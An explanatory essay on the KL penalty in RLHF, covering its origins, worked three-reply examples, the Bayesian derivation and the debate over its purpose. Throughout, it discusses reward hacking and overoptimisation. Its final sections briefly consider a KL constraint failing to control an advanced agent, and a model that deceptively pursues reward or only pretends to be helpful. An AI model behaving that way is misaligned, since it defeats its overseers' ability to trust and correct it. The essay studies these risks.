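# Why the KL penalty in RLHF works, and why its motivation is poorly understood

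## The KL penalty in RLHF and the reasons first given for it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. It suits qualities that people recognise easily but programmers cannot write as a formula, such as whether a summary is faithful or an answer follows the prompt. Most RLHF systems penalise the model for drifting from the model it started as, measuring the drift by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard quantity from information theory. Since 2017 researchers have given at least four different reasons for this penalty, and it is not obvious that one penalty can serve all four purposes.

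### The three stages and the penalised objective

OpenAI's InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) is the usual example of the pipeline. In the first stage, about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those responses. In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training pushes the difference between two responses' numbers towards the log odds that a contractor prefers the first to the second.

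The third stage needs no further labels. The language model samples a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. PPO also limits how far a single update can move the model.

The KL penalty belongs to this third stage. Here the language model under training goes by the name of policy, π: given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. A frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one that came out of the supervised stage, serves as the reference model, π_ref. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

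J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π || π_ref)

The first term, E[r(x, y)], is the reward model's score averaged over the training prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The second contains an average over the same samples:

KL(π || π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence is in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. The policy has drifted by one nat if its typical response is about 2.7 times (e times) as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise.

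This is the "reverse" KL because it averages over the policy's own samples. It is large when the policy often produces something that the reference model would almost never produce, as Lambert explains in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online RLHF textbook. Responses that the policy has stopped producing add nothing to the average. Averaging over the reference model's samples instead gives the "forward" KL, KL(π_ref || π), which behaves differently.

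The penalty coefficient β converts nats of KL divergence into units of reward, so an additional nat is worthwhile only if it increases the reward by at least β.

In training, the penalty takes the form of a deduction from the reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the paper that brought the method to pretrained language models, ran PPO on the modified reward

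R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

whose average over samples is exactly J(π). A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio for the response is a sum of log ratios for the tokens. Training code can therefore deduct β times each token's log ratio as the token appears, and add the reward model's score once, at the end of the response. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the usual arrangement.

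### An example with three replies

Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the reply with the highest score is the one the reference model is least likely to give. The three candidate policies are the reference model itself, a mixed policy with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a policy that always gives the third reply.

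The mixed policy has an expected reward of 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.80. Its divergence is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.70) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.05), or −0.224 + 0.188 + 0.277 = 0.241 nats. For the policy that always gives the third reply, the sum has one term, log(1/0.05), so the divergence is 3.00 nats.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL in nats | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
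| Reference model (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Mixed (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Always the third reply (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 1.70 |

At β = 1, the mixed policy has the highest reward after the KL penalty, and the single-reply policy has the lowest, well below the unchanged reference model. At β = 0.1, the single-reply policy scores highest by a wide margin. It earns 1.2 more units of reward than the mixed policy and has 2.75 more nats of KL divergence, a gain of about 0.44 per nat, so it scores higher than the mixed policy when β is below about 0.44.

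The first reply is less probable under the mixed policy than it was before, so its log ratio is negative and the KL penalty adds 0.56 to its reward at β = 1. The adjusted rewards for the three replies are 0.56, 0.53 and 0.61. They are nearly equal because (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is close to the best possible policy at β = 1, for which a closed formula exists.

### Setting β

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, β = 1 would produce the ranking that β = 0.1 produced before. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's samples. They used a β of 0.1 for summarising news articles, which subtracted a tenth of a standard deviation of reward for each nat of KL divergence, and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, but they shifted their rewards so that the human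 demonstrations averaged zero and did not rescale them, which makes the two papers' coefficients hard to compare.

Ziegler and colleagues ran into a further difficulty. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference model, so the researchers could not compare them fairly. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target divergence and let β vary to reach it:

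error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, clipped to lie between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, β rises by 1 per cent. If the policy is at 15, clipping limits the rise to 2 per cent. Below the target, β shrinks and the policy can move more freely. The target was 10 nats for continuing a story in a positive tone and 6 nats for continuing one descriptively. Ten nats is a large divergence for a continuation of 24 tokens, because it means a typical sample is roughly 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

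This controller holds the policy's drift from the reference model to a target amount, regardless of how much reward that drift brings. With a fixed β, the policy keeps drifting for as long as the added reward exceeds the added penalty. Trainers have mostly gone back to a fixed β. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a course based on the textbook that they now tend to use a small constant value or, in many recipes for reasoning models, no KL term at all.

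### The reasons in the original papers

The KL penalty predates its use with human feedback. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017; first circulated in 2016) took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward minus a penalty for deviating from a prior policy. The prior in this case was a small recurrent network trained on 30,000 songs to write melodies, and 63 per cent of its notes fell in excessively repeated stretches. The researchers built a reward from rules in a counterpoint textbook and maximised E[r]/c − KL, which is the modern objective with c in place of β. Excessive repetition fell to almost nothing. A comparison model trained on the rules alone, without the KL penalty, wrote melodies to which the original network assigned about the same probability as random notes.

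*Sequence Tutor* already gives several reasons for the penalty. The penalty was meant to preserve what the network had learned from data and to keep its samples varied. It also mattered because the reward was incomplete, and the researchers acknowledged this about their music rules. In a second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, they found that the model could exploit the reward by writing the single atom "N" over and over, or a long chain of carbon atoms. They responded by adding terms to the reward.

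The penalty −KL(π || π_ref) equals the policy's entropy (its randomness) plus the average of log π_ref over the policy's samples. The variety comes from the entropy term. Jaques and colleagues also tried a version with only the log π_ref term, and the best policy for that objective is deterministic, meaning it always picks the same note in a given situation. Adding the entropy term makes the best policy random.

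Two years later, a partly overlapping team justified each half separately. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) trained chatbots on a fixed dataset of conversations, without letting them try new replies during training. Estimates of a reply's value are then unreliable wherever the dataset is sparse, and an optimiser comes to favour replies whose value is overestimated. According to the paper, the log π_ref half steers the chatbot towards realistic replies that the dataset is likely to cover, while the entropy half guards against repeating a few dull answers, as dialogue models tend to do.

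Ziegler and colleagues cited both papers when they added the penalty to RLHF, and listed three purposes for it. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus. It keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In their story-continuation tasks, it also helps define the task, because they asked labellers to judge only style and relied on the KL term for "coherence and topicality".

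"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports an experiment that isolates the third purpose, keeping the text coherent. In a "mock sentiment" task, a classifier of positive and negative reviews replaced the human labellers, and its output was treated as the true reward. Some runs optimised the classifier directly, so there was no learned reward model that could be wrong. The researchers still expected unconstrained optimisation to produce incoherent text, and they found that letting the policy move further from the reference model earned more reward but made the samples less natural. The reward was exact but did not measure coherence, so the reference model had to supply it.

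*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) keeps two of the purposes. As an entropy bonus, the KL term keeps the policy trying new summaries and makes it less likely to settle on one kind of output. It also stops the policy from drifting towards summaries unlike those in the reward model's training data. The paper drops the task-definition purpose without saying why, but the omission fits its set-up, in which labellers chose the better of two whole summaries and an incoherent one would presumably have lost. The entropy purpose now covers both exploration during training and varied answers afterwards. These are different benefits, and someone who wants the first may not care about the second.

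InstructGPT kept only one of the earlier reasons for the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty at each token "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model", in which true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. They used a separate method to preserve old abilities, a goal that had been prominent in *Sequence Tutor*. Their first RLHF runs did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation, so they mixed in gradients from GPT-3's original pretraining data, which raise the probability of ordinary text. This term had its own coefficient, γ = 27.8.

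The stated purposes of the KL penalty have kept changing since then. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu et al., 2026) lists two, preserving prior knowledge and mitigating reward hacking (the exploitation of flaws in the reward). It omits diversity, one of the two purposes given six years earlier, and brings back preserving prior knowledge, which InstructGPT had assigned to pretraining gradients.

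### Why the reasons are not interchangeable

The reasons come apart as soon as one asks when the penalty should stop being useful.

If the KL penalty helps by limiting how far the policy exploits errors in the reward model, it should stop being useful when those errors go away. A verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as whether a final answer is correct, should then need little or no penalty. Fresh labels should also be able to replace the penalty. In their "online" runs, Ziegler and colleagues also kept collecting comparisons on the current policy's samples and retraining the reward model, so that it would not have to score text unlike its training data.

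In the three-reply example, the better choice of β depends on whether the scores are correct. Suppose the third reply's score of 2 is a mistake and its true value is 0. Then the reference model is worth 0.25, the mixed policy 0.40 and the single-reply policy 0, so setting β = 1 gives the best of the three and β = 0.1 gives the worst. If the scores are correct, the single-reply policy is worth 2.00, and setting β = 1 instead of 0.1 loses 1.2 units of reward.

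If the KL penalty is meant to preserve variety, it is needed even with a perfect reward model. Whenever one response scores highest, the policy that maximises expected reward gives that response every time, however accurate the score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes this argument and treats the concentration on one or a few responses, which it calls distribution collapse, as a separate problem from a misspecified reward. But diversity alone does not explain why the penalty refers to another model, π_ref, since a plain entropy bonus would also reward variety. Most strings of tokens are gibberish, however, and an entropy bonus alone does not distinguish a variety of sensible responses from a variety of meaningless ones.

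So the reference model needs another justification. According to the task-definition reason, it is needed because it reflects requirements missing from the reward. If this is right, the penalty should matter less as labellers judge more of what is wanted, and the choice of reference model should matter a great deal, since a policy kept close to a model that writes poorly will also write poorly.

The claim that the KL penalty preserves old abilities concerns prompts outside the RLHF training set, but the KL term measures drift only on prompts in that set. Low drift on customers' instructions does not guarantee low drift on French translation. InstructGPT gives a first reason for doubt, because its test scores fell despite the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a larger β would have prevented the fall, and their results bear on two of the reasons given for the penalty.

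Training can become unstable when one update changes the policy too much. PPO has its own limit to prevent this, though the KL penalty can be mistakenly credited with that purpose. He et al. distinguish PPO's limit, which ties the new policy to the current one, from the KL penalty, which ties it to the initial one. Limiting each update does not cap the total distance from the initial policy, because many small updates can add up to a large change.

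### What "not widely understood" might mean

In 2022, Korbak and colleagues wrote that, despite the immense popularity of RLHF, "the motivation for KL penalty is not widely understood". Their statement can be read in two ways.

The first is that a good justification exists but few people know it. The paper itself argues this, calling its account "underappreciated" and deriving the penalty from Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The companion post, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, says more bluntly that KL penalties "aren't a hack; they have a principled justification".

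On the second reading, no single justification fits everything researchers have observed. The paper also offers some support for this reading. Its limitations section acknowledges that the Bayesian account does not explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in experiments by Bai and colleagues. It also acknowledges that the account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β, so practitioners still have to set the size of the penalty largely by guesswork.

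Readers of the post disagreed about whether this was the right justification. One commenter thought that a model should often converge on its single best answer, and that staying close to the original distribution "feels like more of a hack". This commenter instead valued the penalty because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to stay accurate. Another called it "an optimisation hack" and said that anyone who wants diversity should put diversity into the objective. A third defended the justification, arguing that feedback on hard questions may never be good enough to trust without an anchor in existing data. Much of this disagreement is about what a language model is for. Staying close to human text has value in itself if the model is meant to represent a distribution over that text, but the reference model is only a temporary support if the goal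 is to choose the best action.

The dispute is still open. Lambert's chapter describes the KL penalty as the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026 and says it is used to limit overoptimisation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accepts that the penalty can do this but calls it a "last-resort hedge", because training still maximises a wrong reward, only over a smaller set of policies.

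The second reading seems to describe the field better, though the first may well be true of some part of the problem. To judge how large that part is, the following sections test the reasons one by one, starting with the Bayesian derivation.

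## The penalty as Bayesian updating of a language model

Korbak and colleagues begin their defence of the KL penalty with distribution collapse, which pure reward maximisation favours even when the reward is perfect. More exploration would not prevent the collapse, because even an algorithm that tried every possible string equally often would end with a policy that gives only one response. That policy maximises the reward, so Korbak and colleagues locate the flaw in the objective.

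In a footnote, they respond to the obvious objection that someone who asks for a translation or a summary wants only one good one. They answer that a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's most probable output is often poor. Sampling several outputs and using all of them to choose an answer tends to work better. Both answers depend on the model being fallible about which output is best, so they don't apply to a perfect reward, where the top-scoring translation is the best one.

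Collapse can also happen when the objective does not require it. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. Infinitely many texts earn the full reward, so a policy that spread its probability over all of them would have been optimal. Instead, the trained model repeated "Paris" as many times as possible. Both policies have the same expected reward, so which one the model learned depended on accidents of training. Even a tiny KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of the policy closest to the reference model.

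### Deriving the best policy

The argument is the same for every prompt, so x can stay out of the notation. With the penalty included, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the quantities π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

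π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting Z · π*(y) into the objective gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π || π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, so the policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, with a score of β · log Z. Any other policy scores lower by β · KL(π || π*).

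Ziegler and colleagues mentioned the formula for π* in 2019 without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved both the formula and the identity in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022). The penalty measures how far π is from the reference model, whereas the KL(π || π*) in the identity measures how far π is from the target distribution, which already includes the reward.

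In the three-reply example, the replies have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 under the reference model and scores of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the weights are 0.70, 0.25 × 2.718 = 0.680 and 0.05 × 7.389 = 0.369. They add up to Z = 1.749, and dividing each weight by Z gives the first row of the table.

| β | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Expected reward | KL from the reference model, in nats |
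| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000003 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 2.00 | 2.99 |

The best score at β = 1 is log 1.749 = 0.559. The policy that always gives the third reply has a divergence from π* of log(1/0.211) = 1.555 nats, so its score should be 0.559 − 1.555 = −1.00, which matches the direct calculation. The mixed policy (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) scores only 0.0005 below the best.

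Under the reference model, the third reply is one fifth as probable as the second. It scores one point higher, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(1/β). This factor is 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the target puts almost all its probability on one reply, even though the penalty still applies. Korbak and colleagues write that their account explains why models trained with the penalty stay fluent and diverse. The formula alone guarantees only that every response the reference model might give keeps some probability, which may be only 3 in 100 million.

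### Prior, evidence and posterior

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a belief given new evidence. One multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the posterior probabilities, which sum to 1. In π*, the reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the likelihood and Z is the sum of the products.

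To make the Bayesian interpretation literal, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable O and define the probability that O = 1, given a response y, as exp(r(y)), taking β = 1. In their example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r(y)) is the probability that y is inoffensive, and π* is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

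A probability cannot exceed 1, so the derivation requires that rewards never be positive. Any reward with an upper limit can meet this requirement if we subtract a large enough constant, but a reward with no upper limit cannot. Subtracting the same constant from every reward multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z. In the three-reply example, subtracting 2 gives scores of −2, −1 and 0, and hence likelihoods of 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.095, 0.092 and 0.050, and dividing by their sum, 0.237, gives 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211 as before.

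We can use the same numbers to sample from π* without training. We draw a reply from the reference model, keep it with probability 0.135, 0.368 or 1 depending on which reply it is, and otherwise draw again. The replies we keep follow π* exactly. About 24 per cent of draws are kept at β = 1, and 5 per cent at β = 0.1.

The prior affects the result considerably. Korbak (2024) points out in the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* that the penalty becomes a plain entropy bonus if the prior is uniform. In the example, at β = 1, a uniform prior would give the third reply a probability of 0.67, whereas the actual reference model gives it 0.21.

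Nobody can compute Z for real text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^113 strings of 24 tokens. Variational inference is a standard method for approximating posteriors of this kind. It searches a tractable family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior, usually in reverse KL. Here the family is every distribution that the network can represent with some setting of its weights. By the identity above, minimising KL(π || π*) is the same as maximising J(π), and estimating J(π) from samples does not require Z.

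Textbooks on variational inference call this objective the evidence lower bound. At β = 1, with rewards shifted so that none is positive, it satisfies

log p(O = 1) ≥ E[r(y)] − KL(π || π_ref)

The left side is the log probability that a sample from the reference model passes the test O, which in the example is log 0.237 = −1.44. The right side is the usual RLHF objective, and the gap between the two is KL(π || π*). On this account, the KL penalty follows from the goal of approximating a posterior and is not a separate addition to the reward.

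### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues think the most useful consequence of the Bayesian view is that it separates modelling from inference. Modelling means deciding which distribution over responses one wants, and inference means producing samples from that distribution or something close to it. Ordinary descriptions of RLHF don't separate the two, because the developer picks a reward and a β, runs PPO and looks at the output.

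Their example of a modelling choice is a chatbot that must never curse but may otherwise behave as before. The target is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · b(y) / Z

where b(y) is 0 if y contains a curse and 1 if it does not. (Korbak and colleagues print the two values the wrong way round, and Korbak repeats the slip in the thesis, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.) Responses with curses get probability zero, and all others keep their probabilities relative to one another. If the reference model curses in 2 per cent of its responses, every clean response becomes about 2 per cent more probable, and nothing else changes.

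This target diverges from the reference model by only −log 0.98, or 0.02 nats. In general, conditioning a distribution on an event of probability p gives a KL divergence from the original of exactly −log p nats. The 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for some of their story continuations is enough to condition on an event that happens once in 22,000 samples.

Once the target π* is fixed, the developer can reach it in several ways. They can discard responses with curses and sample again, which needs no training but wastes samples. They can steer the model's choice of tokens as it writes, as in weighted decoding. They can also train a network towards the target, which takes a lot of computation at first but little for each later response. The first method samples exactly from π*, while a trained network may be unable to represent it.

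The separation also helps diagnose failures. If a trained chatbot behaves badly, either the target was wrong or training failed to reach it, and the two faults have different remedies. A developer could in principle draw samples from the target by some slow and accurate method and check their quality before starting a training run. This is easiest for mild targets, because if only one sample in a billion passes the filter, the developer won't be able to collect many to inspect.

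### Does generative distributional control show that RL is the wrong frame?

Korbak and colleagues then argue that reinforcement learning is a poor description of what RLHF does. As evidence, they cite Khalifa and colleagues' generative distributional control. This method defines a target distribution, π*, and trains the policy to minimise the forward KL, KL(π* || π), which is averaged over samples from the target. Korbak and colleagues report that it produces results comparable to those of KL-penalised RL.

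The training algorithm looks much like reinforcement learning. It samples a text y from the policy π, computes the weight P(y)/π(y), where P is the target before division by Z, and adjusts the policy in proportion to that weight so that underrepresented texts become more probable. Unlike a reward, the weight cannot be maximised on average, because its average over the policy's samples is Σ P(y) = Z for any policy that gives every possible text some probability.

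Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues trace the difference to the gradient. When a reward depends on the policy's own weights, as both P(y)/π(y) and the KL penalty do, the gradient of the average reward has an extra term for the change in the reward itself. For the KL penalty, this term averages to zero because probabilities always sum to 1, so ordinary RL algorithms can ignore it. For P(y)/π(y), the term is not zero, but distributional control omits it by design and therefore optimizes something other than the average reward.

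Korbak and colleagues draw from this what they call a double dissociation. Maximising reward without minimising divergence leads to degenerate text, while minimising divergence without RL works well. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because of the divergence minimisation, not the reward maximisation.

The term "double dissociation" comes from neuropsychology, where it describes a pair of patients, one of whom has lost ability A and kept B, while the other has lost B and kept A. The RLHF argument has only one outcome, good text, so it resembles an ordinary ablation, in which researchers remove one ingredient at a time. Such an ablation is still worth doing, but both halves of the argument have problems.

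Distributional control drops the RL objective but keeps the preferences, which are built into its target distribution. Minimising the divergence from π_ref alone would return π_ref unchanged. As β approaches zero, the penalised objective becomes pure reward maximisation and π* concentrates on the top-scoring responses. A method that minimised its distance from that target would also collapse. Whether a method works therefore seems to depend on its target, whatever the procedure for reaching it is called.

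The claim that RL without the penalty degenerates also needs qualifying. Korbak and colleagues cite examples from translation, summarisation, dialogue and several other tasks, where flaws in the reward may have contributed to the damage. The reasoning models that Lambert describes are trained without a KL penalty, and they show that an objective with a degenerate optimum can still produce a useful model. They do not refute the mathematics, because they mostly learn from verifiable rewards and their training stops long before any theoretical optimum.

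Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues give a better reason to care about the distinction. Some preferences concern the whole set of outputs. For example, a developer might want half of a model's biographies to be about women, which can't be judged from a single biography. The 2022 paper states that reward maximisation "cannot" express such a constraint. The thesis softens this to "cannot be easily defined", which is correct.

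Suppose 20 per cent of the biographies the reference model writes are about women. If each of these earns a reward r and there is no penalty, the best policy writes only about women. With the penalty, the reward multiplies the odds of writing about a woman by exp(r/β). Reaching 50 per cent means raising the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of 4, which takes a reward of about 1.39 at β = 1. The KL-penalised objective can therefore reach the balanced target, but it doesn't include a procedure for finding the required reward. Distributional control supplies one by starting from the desired frequency.

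Distributional control is in turn close enough to RL to borrow its methods. Its gradient estimates were noisy, a problem that RL usually handles by subtracting a baseline from the reward. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues subtracted Z from the weights and found that training became more stable with small batches, needed fewer samples and satisfied the constraints better.

### Why exp(r/β) should count as evidence

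The Bayesian interpretation needs no further justification when the reward is the log probability that a text has some property. But for most RLHF rewards, only the difference between two texts' scores is meaningful, as the log odds that a labeller prefers one to the other.

Such a score can be read as evidence. Under the reward model's assumptions, the probability that response y beats a rival with score R is 1/(1 + exp(R − r(y))). If the rival is far better, this is nearly exp(r(y) − R), which is proportional to exp(r(y)). So at β = 1, π* is roughly the reference model's distribution over responses, conditioned on the response having beaten a far better rival. That is an odd thing to condition on, but it is an event, as Bayesian conditioning requires.

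A smaller β raises the likelihood exp(r) to a higher power, 1/β. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 corresponds to winning 50 comparisons, each with an independent judge. If labellers favour one response over another by two to one, the update multiplies its relative probability by 2^50, or about 10^15. Training presumably stops far short of this target. The 50 verdicts are also not independent, because they all come from one reward model. If it scores a response too high, the same error counts 50 times.

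Bayes' rule does not determine β. Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 and remark that any other value can be absorbed into the reward, which is true but doesn't explain how large the reward should be. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues call β a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning". β can also be treated as the multiplier that enforces a limit on KL divergence. For example, the table's policy for β = 0.5 has the highest reward of any policy within 1.11 nats of the reference model. The developer then has to justify the limit. The goal itself determines r/β only in cases like the biographies, where someone knows what the final distribution should look like.

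The word "Bayesian" can also mislead, because the "posterior" is only over responses and assumes that the reward is right. Bayesian updating about what people want would start with a range of possible reward functions and narrow it as labels came in. RLHF uses a single reward function, and π* does not become more or less cautious depending on how much data that function was trained on.

Korbak and colleagues take their derivation from control as inference, a general programme for recasting decision problems as Bayesian ones. A related criticism of this programme predates the RLHF debate. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu found that a popular version of it performs poorly even on very basic problems, because it neglects the value of exploring to learn about an uncertain environment. The objection has limited force against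 ordinary RLHF, where the policy has little to discover because the reward model is fixed and each prompt gets one response. It matters more when the model acts over many steps or when researchers keep collecting new labels on its outputs. O'Donoghue and colleagues also showed that a small modification repairs the framework, so their criticism applies to the approximation rather than to the idea of treating RL as inference.

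Korbak and colleagues may have conceded too much when they admitted that their account does not explain the square-root relation between reward and KL divergence. Suppose that rewards for the reference model's samples follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Weighting the samples by exp(r/β) raises the average reward by σ²/β, and the resulting divergence is σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

gain in reward = σ · √(2 · KL)

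which is the square-root relation. It holds among the ideal policies for different values of β, however, while Bai and colleagues observed it over the course of training. To explain their finding one would also have to show that a policy in training passes close to these ideal policies on its way, and the Bayesian account has nothing to say about the route.

### A principle or a hack

Treating the reference model as a prior needs a justification, and this was the main point of contention in the online discussion of the paper. The commenter who found closeness to the original distribution more of a "hack" asked why staying near web text should produce ten varied answers for someone who wanted them. The commenter thought it would be more direct to reward each attempt for solving the problem given that the earlier attempts had failed, since a near-copy of a failed attempt would then receive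 little reward. Another reader argued that a weather forecaster should spread probability over several outcomes, but someone who knows the shortest path through a maze gains nothing by sometimes taking the second shortest. Jacob Hilton suggested that PPO's own limit on updates could replace the penalty.

Those who defended the prior argued, without relying on variety, that a model of human text already captures much of what people want, so the reward only has to adjust it. A reward model then needs to be accurate only on text fairly similar to human text, which is much easier than being accurate everywhere. They added that a good Bayesian would not trust a reward model blindly.

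Korbak's thesis develops this defence. It argues for staying close to human text, even though that text is full of bias and falsehood, because nobody will ever be certain of having the right reward function. It is hard to specify one for a highly capable agent, and hard to stop the agent from finding an unexpected way to maximise it. Staying close to a human prior could also keep a model's behaviour understandable and rule out actions that no person would think of.

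This argument is reasonable, but it differs from the paper's original one, which held that the penalty was necessary even if the reward was perfect. The thesis justifies the prior on the grounds that the reward is imperfect, which brings the Bayesian account much closer to the older view that the penalty protects against errors in the reward model. The critics could accept this defence and still deny that a perfect reward would need a penalty.

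"Web text" is also a loose description of the prior, because the reference model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning. In InstructGPT's case, the penalty keeps the policy close to a model that imitates about 40 contractors. Korbak accounts for this by treating alignment as a series of updates in which the posterior from one stage becomes the prior for the next. Pretraining supplies the first prior, and fine-tuning and RLHF each revise it. The quality of the prior used in RLHF therefore depends on the quality of the earlier stages.

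Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that a KL constraint does not reliably control an advanced RL agent, even when the reference model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, such as a careful person's behaviour. Their argument uses algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex a pattern is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

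Predictors seem to be a weak barrier because a cautious predictor leaves some small probability for behaviour it has never seen. If that probability is one in a million, a policy that always behaves this way has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the predictor. At β = 0.02 the penalty is only 0.28 units of reward, so an agent would still gain from the behaviour if an error in the reward raised its score by more than that. The trusted person might never have acted that way, but the penalty depends on the predictor's estimate of what the person might do, which can be least accurate in unfamiliar situations.

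### RLHF as conditioning a predictor

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) develop the Bayesian account differently in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of the data that people collect from the world. A prompt conditions it on a particular text having appeared. Fine-tuning with a reward might condition it on something less direct, such as the text satisfying a certain description. They call the idea that RLHF produces a predictor conditioned in this way the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" and judge it plausible but uncertain.

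They care about the answer because it affects safety. If the trained model is still a predictor, developers can try to choose a condition under which the predicted text comes from a harmless source. If training has turned it into an agent that pursues reward, changing the condition will not stop it from pursuing that goal, perhaps deceptively. The mathematics of π* cannot settle this question, because it fixes only the probabilities of responses to the training prompts. A predictor and an agent could both produce those probabilities and still behave differently from each other on other prompts. Korbak therefore separates the proven claim, that the optimum of the RLHF objective is a conditional distribution, from the stronger hypothesis about trained models.

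Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways the hypothesis could fail. The first starts from the fact that a language model that predicts people must contain machinery for modelling how they pursue goals. Training might make that machinery control the model's own output and discard the rest. In the second, the condition that RLHF imposes might be so complicated that the network can more easily represent a simple agent that works out what will earn reward. They think a KL penalty could help prevent the first failure by forcing the model to remain capable of general prediction. Mixing pretraining data into RLHF, as InstructGPT did, might do the same.

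Even if the hypothesis is true, the developer may not know what the condition is. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a reward of 1 for pictures with a cat and 0 for all others, which they equate with conditioning on the picture containing a cat. The two are close only when β is small. If the reference model shows a cat in 10 per cent of its pictures, the target shows one in 23 per cent at β = 1 and in 99.96 per cent at β = 0.1.

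A reward for beauty is much less clear. High scores could reflect a more beautiful world, the particular rater's taste, or a flatterer who wants the rater's approval. A reward for helpfulness fits both a helpful AI and one that pretends to be helpful. Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the condition explicit by asking people for the probability that an output has a stated property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Failing that, they recommend a reward with upper and lower limits. If the limits are 2 units apart and β is 1, the probability of one response relative to another can increase by at most a factor of e², about 7.4.

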